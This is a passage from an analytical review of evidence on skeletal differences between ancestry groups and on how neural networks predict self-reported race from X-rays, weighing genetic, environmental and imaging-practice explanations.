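The national survey found a difference of about 0.6 at the femoral neck, so ancestry could account for all of it. But the estimate is rough, because sampling error alone could put the correlation anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17, which would predict a difference of 0.2 to 1.2.

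A correlation with ancestry also doesn't prove that genes for bone are responsible, because ancestry can correlate with living conditions even among people with the same label. African ancestry averaged 81% among the women from the Southeast and 72% among those from the Northeast, and the southeastern women had about 5 kg more body fat. Ochs-Balcom and colleagues adjusted the correlations for age and region, but not for income or education. *Biogeographic Ancestry Is Associated with Higher Total Body Adiposity*, a Boston survey, shows the effect such adjustments can have. Body mass index was 1.10% higher for each additional 10 points of West African ancestry, but adjusting for social and behavioural factors reduced this to 0.62%.

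Admixture mapping is less prone to this problem. Two women with the same overall ancestry may have inherited a particular stretch of chromosome from ancestors on different continents. Which version each woman inherited is largely chance, so it is unlikely to be related to her income. Ochs-Balcom and colleagues tested 570,282 positions this way and found a region of chromosome 19 where each copy of European origin was associated with a femoral neck density 0.04 g/cm² lower.

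This is the most direct evidence here for a genetic cause, but the estimated effect is probably too large. At an average position in the genome, Black Americans have about 1.6 more copies of African origin than White Americans. This one region would therefore explain 0.065 of the 0.076 g/cm² difference between women in their fifties in the national survey, even though many genes affect bone density. A search of half a million positions tends to pick out those where chance has exaggerated the effect.

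### Studies of children

Gordon, Fleisch and colleagues examined 557 teenagers in Massachusetts for *Associations of ethnicity, skin tone, and genome-wide sequencing with bone mineral density* (2024). Whole-body bone density, adjusted for age, sex and height, was 0.92 standard deviations higher in the 75 Black teenagers than in the 359 White ones. The researchers also summarised the teenagers' genotypes as a few scores, the first of which mainly separated Black from White participants. When they included both this score and race in the analysis, the difference associated with race fell to 0.26 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that genetic similarity predicts bone density better than race does.

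The data can do little to separate the genetic score from the race label, because the two nearly coincide. Black participants averaged 7.8 on the score and White participants −1.9, with standard deviations of only 1.5 and 0.25. Including both widened the margin of error for race from about 0.28 to 0.75. Comparisons within each group are more informative, and they showed no association between the score and density. But the estimate for Black teenagers was so uncertain that the association found in the whole sample could also exist among them.

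In the study, about 80% of the White teenagers' families had incomes above $100,000, compared with 41% of the Black teenagers' families. Adjusting for income and for the mother's age, education and marital status barely changed the results, so these factors don't seem to explain the difference. However, income at age 17 is an imperfect measure of conditions throughout childhood.

*BMD Loci Contribute to Ethnic and Developmental Differences in Skeletal Fragility* (Medina-Gómez, Chesi and colleagues, 2015) compared 3,994 children in Rotterdam, aged about 6, who were scanned on the same machine and grouped by genetic ancestry instead of self-reported ethnicity. Children of mostly African ancestry had a whole-body bone density 0.044 g/cm² higher than children of mostly European ancestry. Adjusting for age, sex, height, fat mass and lean mass reduced the difference to 0.023 g/cm², so growth and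 build accounted for about half of it.

Some children in the European group also had African ancestry, up to 49%. Their bone density was about 0.0003 g/cm² higher for each percentage point of African ancestry, which would amount to 0.03 g/cm² for a child with entirely African ancestry. This is close to the adjusted difference between the groups, as one would expect if ancestry were the cause. However, mixed-ancestry families may live in different conditions from other families in the same city.

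The team then examined 61 variants that earlier studies, mostly of people of northern European ancestry, had linked to bone density, and counted how many density-raising copies each child carried. On average, the density-raising version made up 53.7% of the copies in children of African ancestry, compared with 49.5% for European and 48.7% for East Asian ancestry. The count is a poor guide to differences in density between groups. East Asian children had a lower average count than European children but a higher adjusted density (0.559 versus 0.552 g/cm²). After the team allowed for ancestry, the count explained only 2.6% of the variation in density.

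Medina-Gómez and colleagues suggest that natural selection made these variants more common in Africa or less common elsewhere. Five of their six tests favoured selection over chance, but a test designed to detect unusually large differences between populations found no significant evidence of them (p = 0.68).

### Genes, height and proportions

*The genetic architecture and evolution of the human skeletal form* (2023) is the largest genetic study of skeletal proportions and uses data from UK Biobank. Kun, Javan and colleagues trained a neural network on 297 whole-body DXA images on which people had marked 14 points, such as the hips, knees and elbows. The network then marked the same points on about 39,000 other images. The researchers used these points to calculate the lengths of the main limb bones and the torso and the widths of the shoulders and hips, and divided each by the person's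 height. Measurements from repeat scans of 667 people, taken about two years apart, correlated above 0.99.

The genetic analysis of 31,221 people of White British ancestry identified 145 locations in the genome associated with skeletal proportions. Common genetic variants accounted for roughly 20–50% of the variation, depending on the proportion and the method.

These percentages apply only within this population and can't show why two populations differ. If a gardener plants the same mixture of seeds in good and poor soil, the variation in height within each plot may be entirely genetic even though the soil causes the difference in average height between the plots. Kun and colleagues studied a single ancestry group, so they didn't measure differences between populations, though their results make it plausible that genes also affect proportions in other populations.

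The study helps to show how much of a difference in bone length is due to height. Long-bone lengths had a correlation of about 0.88 with height, so if one group is taller than another by a d of 0.5, its long bones should be longer by a d of about 0.44 without any difference in proportions. The ratio of shin to thigh length had a correlation of only 0.12 with height. A height difference of a full standard deviation would therefore produce a d of only 0.12 in this ratio, so the relatively long shins of Black Americans are unlikely to be a by-product of height.

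If hip axis length scales in proportion to height, height accounts for only about a third of the 4.4 mm difference between Black and White men in the Manchester study, and about 60% of the 5.9 mm difference between South Asian and White men. Height can't explain why the Black men had thicker forearm cortices, because they were shorter on average than the White men, and shorter men would be expected to have thinner cortices.

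Kun and colleagues also found that arm and leg proportions share many genetic influences, while torso length and body width are largely independent of them. If differences between populations follow the same pattern, measuring several limb proportions would provide much less new information than measuring one limb proportion and the width of the shoulders or hips.

### Similar ancestry in different countries

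Researchers can also compare migrants and their descendants with people in the country of origin. If a bone difference depends on ancestry, it should persist after migration.

Findings from West Africa differ from those in the United States and Britain. In *Inflammatory status, body composition and ethnic differences in bone mineral density*, a British study of older people, femoral neck density was one standard deviation higher in African Caribbean than in European men after adjustment for age and height, and 0.77 standard deviations higher among women. Gambian women, however, have less bone mineral than White British women, even after adjustment for body size. *The Gambian Bone and Muscle Ageing Study* found spine densities low enough to count as osteoporosis against reference values, although only 0.4–3% of participants reported a hip fracture.

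Living conditions differ greatly between these countries. *Diurnal Rhythms of Bone Turnover Markers in Three Ethnic Groups* compared about 30 older people from each of three countries:

| | Britain | The Gambia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, kg | 79.1 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| Height, m | 1.72 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Calcium in diet, mg per day | 1,076 | 282 | 546 |

In the American survey, each extra kilogram of body weight was associated with 0.0035 g/cm² more bone density at the femoral neck. If the same relationship holds for Gambians, their lower weight alone would lower their density by 0.08 g/cm², about as much as the difference between Black and White Americans. But the comparison of Gambian and British women already adjusted for body size, so something else must contribute.

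Low calcium intake is a possible cause of ethnic differences in bone density, but its role isn't simple. *Ethnic differences in calcium, phosphate and bone metabolism* (Redmond, Jarjou and colleagues, 2014) reports that Black Americans consume less calcium than White Americans but have denser bones.

Hip shape seems to depend less on country of residence. Zengin and colleagues report that, after correction for body size, the hip axis is shorter in women living in The Gambia and in men of Gambian descent living in Britain than in White British people. A difference that persists across such different conditions probably has a large inherited component. However, the evidence is limited because it compares women in one country with men in the other. Emigrants may also be healthier or wealthier than those who stay, and African Caribbeans are only a rough stand-in for Gambian migrants because their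 ancestors came from many parts of Africa and elsewhere.

Differences in measurement can also look like effects of migration. They are one possible reason why Chinese women in UK Biobank were found to have shallower hip sockets than women in Shanghai.

### Boas's immigrant families

The best-known study of change between generations concerns the skull. From 1908 to 1910, the anthropologist Franz Boas and 13 assistants measured 17,821 European immigrants and their children in New York. Most anthropologists at the time regarded the cephalic index (head width as a percentage of head length) as a fixed mark of race. Boas found that it differed between European-born and American-born children of the same group.

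Boas published the raw data in 1928, and two teams reanalysed them about 75 years later. Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, in *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (2003), calculated these averages for people aged 25 and under, adjusted for age and sex:

| Group | Born in Europe | Born in America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemian | 85.9 | 85.0 | −1.0 |
| Central Italian | 82.1 | 83.0 | +0.9 |
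| East European Jewish | 84.6 | 82.9 | −1.7 |
| Hungarian and Slovak | 85.4 | 84.8 | −0.6 |
| Polish | 84.4 | 84.3 | −0.1 |
| Scottish | 79.5 | 78.4 | −1.1 |
| Sicilian | 79.0 | 80.3 | +1.4 |

The difference was statistically significant in the four largest groups: Bohemians, Central Italians, Jews and Sicilians.

Boas emphasised the Jewish and Sicilian children, whose averages were 5.7 points apart among those born in Europe and 2.6 among those born in America. With a standard deviation of about 3.4 within each group, a classifier based on head shape would have told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.88 among the children born in Europe, but only 0.71 among those born in America. However, these two groups changed the most. Across all seven groups, the standard deviation of the averages fell only from 2.6 to 2.3.

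Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz concluded from the same data that Boas was wrong. *Reassessment of Cranial Plasticity in Man* (Sparks, 2001) had already called the differences between parents and children negligible compared with those between ethnic groups. Sparks and Jantz estimated the heritability of head length (0.55), head breadth (0.61) and face breadth (0.49), and took these estimates as evidence that genes matter more than the environment.

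In their reply, *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form*, Gravlee and colleagues objected that heritability describes variation under existing conditions and doesn't show how much a trait would change under new ones. They also argued that Boas had never claimed the environment was the main influence on head shape. The two teams got largely similar numbers. Head shape changed by a small but real amount within a generation, and most differences between the groups remained.

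It is less clear that America caused the change. Jantz (2004), in *The Meaning and Consequences of Morphological Variation*, points to several other possibilities:

- Jewish families in Europe swaddled their infants and laid them in ways that could have shaped the head, and gave up the practice in America. Boas later found a similar change among Armenians who had also changed how they cared for infants.
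- Sicilian children born in the two countries had nearly the same index at ages 5–6. It then stayed fairly stable with age among the American-born but was lower in older European-born children, so the change may have happened in Sicily.
- Immigrants were more likely to marry outside their home village. A study of Swiss families in Switzerland and California linked such marriages to changes in head size.

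The groups also entered different environments in America. Jewish immigrants earned an average of $13.15 a week in 1909 and southern Italians $9.61. In Boas's data, American-born Jewish boys were 1.7 cm taller than European-born Jewish boys of the same age and had longer heads, whereas American-born Sicilian boys were no taller than their European-born counterparts and had shorter heads. Better nutrition could explain the Jewish boys' longer heads, since head length tends to increase with height, but it couldn't explain why Jewish children's heads also became narrower.

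Comparing children with their own parents removes the objection that later immigrants came from a different population than earlier ones. A child's cephalic index correlated with the average of the parents' at 0.64 for children born in Europe and 0.43 for those born in America. A change that affected every child equally would not have lowered the correlation, so some families' children probably changed more than others. Even so, the time between the mother's arrival and the child's birth explained less than 2% of the variation in any group.

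### Changes over a longer period

Skulls have changed more over several generations. Jantz measured 611 White and 422 Black Americans born between 1850 and 1970. In White Americans, the height of the braincase rose from about 88% to 92% of its overall size, while the breadth of its base fell from 85% to 82%. Jantz attributes this to changes in how the skull base grows, probably because of better nutrition and health. Softer food may also have contributed, but *Mapping genetic variants for cranial vault shape in humans* cites research in which diet had only a small effect on skull shape.

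Genes could also have played some part. More marriages between communities changed the mix of ancestry, and infant deaths fell from over 200 per 1,000 births to under 10, so many children survived who would once have died. The sources of the skeletons add another uncertainty, because the older ones came from anatomical collections and many of the newer ones from forensic cases.

Black Americans' skulls changed in the same direction, starting about 20 years later. Changes in living conditions that affect two groups can therefore alter skull shape considerably in both without removing the difference between them.

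## Neural networks that predict race from radiographs

The question of whether a neural network can tell a patient's race from bone comes mainly from the study by Gichoya and colleagues. The team had released the work a year earlier as a preprint, *Reading Race*, which lists them alphabetically as Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021). The published version dropped one experiment and revised some results. For example, the AUC for mammograms was 0.84 in one of the preprint's tables and 0.91 in another, but 0.81 in the journal.

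### How the networks learned the task

The chest X-rays came from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (17% Black patients), CheXpert from Stanford (5%), and Emory University's own images from Atlanta (47%). The networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White, with self-reported race as the label.

The team left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them in different ways, and left out groups such as Native Americans because they were too small. This probably made the task easier, since Hispanic Americans often have mixed ancestry and leaving them out makes the remaining groups more distinct. Howells similarly made his groups more distinct by choosing skulls from populations with a narrow origin.

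For the chest X-rays, training went roughly as follows:

1. The team started with standard networks that already worked on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.
2. They shrank each X-ray to between 224 and 320 pixels on a side.
3. They trained the network on labelled X-rays from 60–75% of the patients. During training, software randomly mirrored the images, rotated them by up to 15° and zoomed in or out by up to 10%.
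4. They used another 10–12.5% of patients to monitor progress, and calculated the AUC on the rest.

Because of the random zooming, the same patient's bones appear at different sizes during training, so a network trained this way can't rely much on the absolute size of a rib or collarbone. It could still use the ratios and angles between bones, which zooming doesn't change.

### Accuracy by body part

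The table gives AUCs for identifying Black patients. The last column gives the separation D that would produce the first AUC if the network's scores followed bell curves.

| Image | Patients | AUC, same collection | AUC, other hospitals | Equivalent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 53,073–90,518 per collection | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 | 2.5 |
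| Neck X-ray, from the side | 997 | 0.91 | Not tested | 1.9 |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 | Not tested | 1.6 |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | Not tested | 1.2 |

Testing a network at a hospital that supplied none of its training images guards against cues peculiar to one hospital, such as a local way of labelling films, but not against cues that recur in many American hospitals. If Black patients were X-rayed at the bedside more often than other patients in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, a network could use that difference to predict race in all three places.

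At other hospitals, the AUC for Asian patients fell more, to between 0.91 and 0.97. The lowest values came from networks trained in Boston or Stanford and tested at Emory. One possible reason is that "Asian" covers a mix of East and South Asian patients that varies by city.

The hand and neck X-rays show bone most clearly but gave lower AUCs than the chest X-rays. This is not evidence against bone as a cue to race, because the hand and neck networks had far fewer examples to learn from. The hand network trained on about 480 images, while each chest network trained on well over 100,000.

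The hand result is also uncertain. The journal article gives an AUC of 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.89, which excludes 0.91. About 138 hands were available for testing. The neck network's test set had about 1,000 images, but they came from only about 100 patients, about 25 of them Black. Counting each patient once would widen that network's published margin of error from about ±0.02 to roughly ±0.08.

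Even an AUC of 0.87 from the hand is surprisingly high. The hand collection was built for assessing bone age in children, and in the Cincinnati study, differences in maturity predicted race with an AUC of only 0.56 even when the child's age was known. A network can't learn hundreds of faint cues from 480 images, so the hand network probably relied on a few fairly strong ones. These cues could be in the proportions or cortices of the hand bones, in soft tissue, or in how technicians produced and scanned the films. A test on hand X-rays from another hospital would help separate these possibilities, but the team did not run one.

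### Body build, disease, age and sex

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. They first tested how well facts in the patients' records alone could predict it.

| Information given to the program | Collection | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Whether the hospital had recorded a BMI | CheXpert | 0.52 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 |
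| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory | 0.64–0.65 |

Banerjee and colleagues also held some of these factors roughly constant. They trained separate networks on underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients and still got AUCs of 0.89–0.98. Networks restricted to X-rays with no abnormal finding did about as well as those trained on all patients. Accuracy was similar in men and women and did not rise steadily with age. The team had expected it to rise with age if the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of worse living conditions.

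The team also trained a network on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases, and its AUC of only 0.75 fits this picture less well. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the drop. But the drop is much larger than in the other tests of recorded factors, and the article's main text doesn't discuss it.

The low AUC for BMI also does not rule out body build as a cue, because BMI is calculated only from weight and height. Of two men with a BMI of 28, one may have more muscle on his shoulders and the other more fat around his waist, and a chest X-ray shows much of that difference. If Black and White patients within a narrow BMI band differ in build, a network could still use that difference to predict race.

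Factors that each predict race weakly can also predict it well together. If they were independent, 24 factors with an AUC of 0.65 each would together reach an AUC of 0.97, as would eight factors with an AUC of 0.75 each. A researcher who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The combined test in the last row of the table partly answers this objection by showing that these recorded factors are not enough. But it covers only what hospitals wrote down, which doesn't include the slope of the ribs, the width of the shoulders, the thickness of the chest wall or how the patient stood. A network can extract all of these from the image. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

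### Fine detail and broad shapes

The next experiments altered the images. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to fine ones that carry edges and texture. The team removed either the fine or the broad waves from the images, turned what remained back into pictures and trained a new network on them.

Networks trained on the broad waves did well until the pictures were severely blurred. Those trained on the fine waves also did well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. In the preprint, a network given only a band of fairly broad waves identified White patients with an AUC of 0.86, and one given only a band of much finer waves reached 0.84. Only the network given the finest band did clearly worse, at 0.75.

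The authors correctly concluded from this that information about race is present at every scale, but it needn't come from a different cue at each one. A sharp edge contains both broad and fine waves, so the outline of a rib survives both kinds of filter. It appears as a soft band when the fine waves are removed and as a thin line when the broad waves are removed. Removing the broad waves also removes most differences in overall brightness, so the networks can't have needed those differences, but it leaves much of the skeleton's geometry in place.

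Shrinking the images gives a better idea of which bone features could matter. Banerjee and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR images of different sizes. The pixel sizes in the table assume an image 40 cm wide.

| Pixels per side | Size of one pixel | AUC, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 cm | 0.63 |
| 16 | 2.5 cm | 0.72 |
| 40 | 1 cm | 0.84 |
| 80 | 5 mm | 0.92 |
| 160 | 2.5 mm | 0.96 |
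| 320 | 1.25 mm | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.8 mm | 0.98 |

The AUC is already 0.96 with 2.5 mm pixels. Pixels of that size cannot show the spongy lattice inside bones, and a 0.3 mm difference in cortical thickness is about an eighth of a pixel, so the networks are unlikely to rely mainly on such details. The number, spacing and slope of the ribs remain visible, as do the collarbones and the width of the chest.

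At 16 pixels per side, individual ribs merge, but the AUC is still 0.72. The signal at that resolution must come from something coarse, such as the outline of the body or the relative brightness of large areas. The networks trained on fine detail had little of this coarse information and still performed well, so the X-rays must contain more than one usable cue.

The team also added noise or blur to only the test images. This lowered the AUCs a great deal, though the preprint's text and table give different figures. In the table, the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.72 with noise and to 0.64 with blur. The AUCs may have fallen partly because the network had never trained on noisy or blurred images, so these figures may understate how much information about race such images contain.

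### Where in the chest the information lies

Banerjee and colleagues used software to separate the lungs from the rest of each X-ray. A network trained on whole X-rays identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 from the original image, 0.85 from everything except the lungs and 0.74 from the lungs alone.

This doesn't separate bone from soft tissue. The "lung" region of a chest X-ray includes every rib that crosses the lungs, and the rest includes the spine, shoulders and most of the collarbones, along with the heart, muscle and fat. Again, the network had not been trained on such cut-out images.

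In a further test, researchers divided each picture into a grid of nine squares and trained a new network on each square alone. The AUCs are for distinguishing White patients from all others.

| | Left of picture | Centre | Right of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Models trained with any one of the nine squares blacked out scored 0.90 or 0.91. No single square is therefore necessary, and a letter marker in one corner can't explain the result.

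Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. That is a fair description of the top row of squares but not of the bottom row. The top squares contain the collarbones, shoulder joints and upper ribs, while in the bottom centre square the heart and upper abdomen largely hide the vertebrae. One would expect roughly this pattern if the networks relied on bone outlines, but soft tissue could also produce it, because the top squares contain the muscle and fat of the neck and shoulders.

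The researchers also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Radiologists on the team examined a sample and found no consistent anatomical pattern. When the team covered the highlighted area with a rectangle, the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.79, according to the preprint. The highlighted areas therefore contributed to the predictions, but the rest of the image still contained a good deal of information about race.

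### The bone density test

Only one experiment targeted bone. The team capped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum and trained new networks on the altered images. The AUC for Black patients was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert. The same type of network had reached 0.94 on unaltered MIMIC-CXR images, so capping the brightness caused no visible loss there. On CheXpert the unaltered result was 0.98, but it came from a different type of network, so the comparison is less clear.

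The authors concluded from this that information about race was not confined to the brightest pixels, such as those in bone. That narrow conclusion is sound, but in their tables they describe the experiment as removing bone density features, which overstates what it removed.

In the patient described earlier, the lung, muscle and spine have grey values of 0, 128 and 255. The cutoff is 60% of 255, or 153, so clipping lowers the spine to 153 and leaves the other two unchanged. The spine is still brighter than the muscle beside it, so its edge remains visible but fainter.

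The second patient, who had a denser spine, had values of 0, 116 and 255. Clipping changes these to 0, 116 and 153. The extra mineral showed only as darker muscle, which clipping does not change.

The software also leaves a rib unchanged where it crosses the lung. Suppose the beam passes through half a centimetre of solid bone in place of soft tissue. By the attenuation figures used earlier, this adds 0.2 to the total, and the first patient's rib has a grey value of about 26. If the rib contained 10% more mineral, the value would be about 29. Both values are far below the cutoff of 153.

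Clipping removes variation within the brightest areas, such as the middle of the spine and parts of the shoulders. Where a vertebra lies behind the heart, both may be brighter than the cutoff, in which case the vertebra's outline also disappears. Clipping also removes variation in bright areas that contain little bone, such as the upper abdomen.

Clipping preserves most of the skeleton's geometry, including the width, spacing, slope and curvature of the ribs, the proportions of the collarbones and the shape of the rib cage. A network that relied entirely on skeletal shape could therefore predict race almost as accurately from clipped images as from the originals. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained, but they don't discuss shape.

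A second reason for caution is that the team trained new networks on the clipped X-rays, and a new network can learn to use whatever information is left. If the spine's brightness and the shape of the ribs both indicated race, a network trained on normal X-rays might use both, while one trained on clipped X-rays might do nearly as well with the ribs alone. The test therefore shows that networks can predict race without the brightest pixels, but not whether they use those pixels when available. The same applies to the experiment that blacked out one square at a time.

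In another test, predicting race from the average brightness of different tissues gave an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. This result and those from clipping and filtering make it unlikely that the networks depend on dense bone looking whiter. That agrees with the scanning studies, in which density at the hip and spine separated Black from White Americans with an AUC of only about 0.66, even under ideal conditions. These experiments did not test shape, which separated the two groups somewhat better in several studies.

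### What human readers can see

Gichoya and colleagues describe the belief that radiologists can't recognise race on an X-ray as widespread but tacit. They did not report a test of it, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested it in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, judged each patient's sex, age group and race from 480 chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. The sample was balanced so that guessing the most common group would not help.

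The radiologists identified patients' sex fairly well, their age much less accurately, and their race only marginally better than by guessing. For comparison, the researchers used CheXzero, a network trained without race labels on chest X-rays and their written reports. Without changing the network, they fitted a simple formula to its internal features, which gave an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women and 0.78 for recognising Black patients.

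The comparison was unequal because the researchers fitted the formula to X-rays labelled with the patient's race but deliberately gave the radiologists no practice. Radiologists have little reason to learn to recognise race from X-rays at work, since a patient's race is rarely in question and nobody tells them whether a guess was right. The study is good evidence that ordinary radiology training doesn't teach this skill, but it doesn't show whether people could learn it.

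No published study appears to have trained readers on a large number of X-rays labelled by race, with feedback, and then tested them on new ones. Readers who improved substantially could describe the features they used, while a lack of improvement would make it more likely that the cues are too faint or too numerous for people to use.

Radiologists' failure to identify race is also weak evidence that the skeleton holds no cue to it. In *Beyond Human Perception* (2018), a network identified sex correctly on 95.9% of 1,531 hand X-rays of people aged 5 to 70. Two radiologists were right 58% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Men's and women's hands differ in size and shape, but the radiologists could make little use of the difference.

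### Replications and simpler networks

Other researchers have confirmed that networks can predict race from chest X-rays. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) used the same CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR patients as the original team, divided in the same way. Their work is therefore a good check on that team's methods, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for other patients.

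Their main subject was the experiment that the journal version left out. Banerjee and colleagues had trained a network to detect disease, frozen it, and replaced only its last layer with one that predicted race. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that networks trained to detect disease probably also learn about race.

Glocker and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays:

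| Network, with only the last layer trained on race | AUC on CheXpert |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Trained only on ordinary photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Not trained at all, with random settings | 0.67–0.75 |

A network trained on photographs of animals and household objects did as well as one trained on chest X-rays, so a high AUC in this test doesn't show that a disease detector has learned to recognise race. The last row, for a network with random settings, matters more for the question of bone. That network has no detector for a rib or a collarbone and only scrambles the picture, but a simple weighted sum of its outputs still separates the groups to some extent. Part of the signal must therefore be fairly crude, such as broad differences in brightness, texture or body outline.

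Training the whole network raised the average AUC by about 0.17. The information behind that gain is harder to extract and may include bone shape.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues got an AUC of 0.66 for race, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.79. It used 1,296 chest X-rays and retrained only the final layers of a network. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this method explains why their own results were different. Glocker and colleagues' results make this plausible. Their networks with only the last layer retrained did much worse than fully trained ones, even with far more images than the earlier study used.

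### Newer results, other bones and other countries

*RadDiff* (2026) used an automated system to compare two sets of X-rays, which a race classifier had assigned to the White and Asian groups with more than 95% confidence. The White set had more overinflated lungs, large hernias of the stomach into the chest, and implanted ports for delivering drugs. The system also found large differences in how often the X-rays looked normal. The paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive the classifier's performance.

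The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Two sets of confidently classified X-rays may differ in ways that the classifier didn't use. In the earlier study, disease labels, including one for implanted devices, predicted race poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 for Asian patients in CheXpert. A system that describes X-rays in the vocabulary of radiology reports would probably also miss a slight difference in the slope or spacing of the ribs, because radiologists seldom write about either.

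*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research that identifies technical factors, especially the X-ray view, as major contributors to race detection. Networks can also predict race from images that contain no bone. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.951 for predicting race from mammograms. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) tested race prediction on brain scans, though one of its datasets had only 84 Black participants.

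There is little evidence from other bones. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier network, designed to grade arthritis on knee X-rays, that could not identify patients' race. Because that network was built for a different task, its failure is only weak evidence that one trained to predict race from knee X-rays would also fail. The original study included no hips, skulls or whole limbs.

There is even less evidence from other countries. Yang and colleagues used large chest X-ray collections from Spain and Vietnam, but neither records race, so they could study race only in the Boston and Stanford data. Banerjee and colleagues cite a network that distinguished American from Chinese patients, but differences between hospitals and machines could easily be mistaken for differences between people. A more useful test would apply a network trained on American X-rays to X-rays from a country such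 as Brazil, where people who call themselves Black have, on average, much more European ancestry than Black Americans do. If the network relied on inherited features of the body, its scores there should correlate more strongly with ancestry than with self-identified race.

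## Exposure settings, image processing and grey levels as the source

Networks might recognise race from how hospitals take X-rays rather than from anything in the body. That would require hospitals to image Black and White patients differently on average, with different machines, views, settings or software. Those differences would also have to leave traces that a network can detect.

Networks can detect such traces. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays by learning where the images came from. *ShortKit-ML* cites research in which the model of scanner used strongly predicted whether an image had a hip fracture label.

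Recognising the hospital would also partly reveal race in a dataset that pools several hospitals. If the three chest collections that Gichoya and colleagues used were combined, about 78% of the Black patients but only 35% of the White patients would come from Emory, so distinguishing the two groups by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.73. Gichoya and colleagues avoided this problem by training on each collection separately. If imaging practice explains their results, it must differ between Black and White patients within hospitals.

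They considered this unlikely because the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged all their patients in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption is doubtful because, for example, very ill patients are more often X-rayed in bed, and illness may differ between racial groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) notes that the X-ray view and the patients' age can both differ between racial groups within a single hospital.

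### Standing and bedside views

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from the back (a PA view). If the patient can't stand, staff usually place the detector behind the back and the beam enters from the front (an AP view). The heart then lies further from the detector and looks larger. The shoulder blades cover more of the lungs, and the collarbones and ribs appear at different angles. A network that relies on the view could therefore seem to rely on the shape of the skeleton.

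For a cue with only two values, such as AP or PA, the AUC is

AUC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂)/2

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of each group with the cue. If 60% of Black patients' X-rays and 45% of White patients' X-rays were AP views, a network that recognised the view perfectly would reach an AUC of only 0.58 from it. To reach 0.97 from the view alone, the proportions would have to differ by 94 percentage points.

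The earlier finding that the view contributes greatly to race detection comes from W. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites. Lotter also reported that reducing the effect of these factors lowered underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of some disease-detecting networks to miss illness more often in some groups than in others. By the formula above, the view can contribute greatly without being enough on its own.

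*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested whether the view explains unequal errors in 117 networks that detect disease. In the Boston data, the racial groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates differed by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. The difference was statistically significant in 114 networks among patients at the same hospital, in 102 among those whose X-rays also had the same view, and in 88 among those who were also in the same age band. Part of that decline is probably because smaller groups make any difference harder to detect. The view and age therefore don't account for most of the unequal false alarms. The study found no significant racial difference in sensitivity, the share of disease cases that a network detects, in either hospital.

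### Counting grey levels

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether grey levels alone reveal race. They used 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from Indiana, Emory, Minnesota and the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, and removed all structure from each image:

1. They divided the value of each pixel by the image's maximum and multiplied by 255.
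2. They counted the pixels at each grey level from 1 to 255. They dropped level 0 because it often comes from processing, such as rotating the image.
3. They converted the counts to percentages of the image.

Each X-ray is then only a list of 255 numbers. Shuffling the pixels would not change the list, so it does not show the ribs, lungs or outline. The team trained a simple neural network and several decision-tree programs to predict race from these lists. The table gives AUCs for distinguishing Black patients from all others.

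| Source of images | Images | Neural network | Best decision-tree program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 9,800 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Minnesota | 7,861 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Emory | 86,783 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Boston | 194,383 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All except Boston | 104,444 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All | 298,827 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

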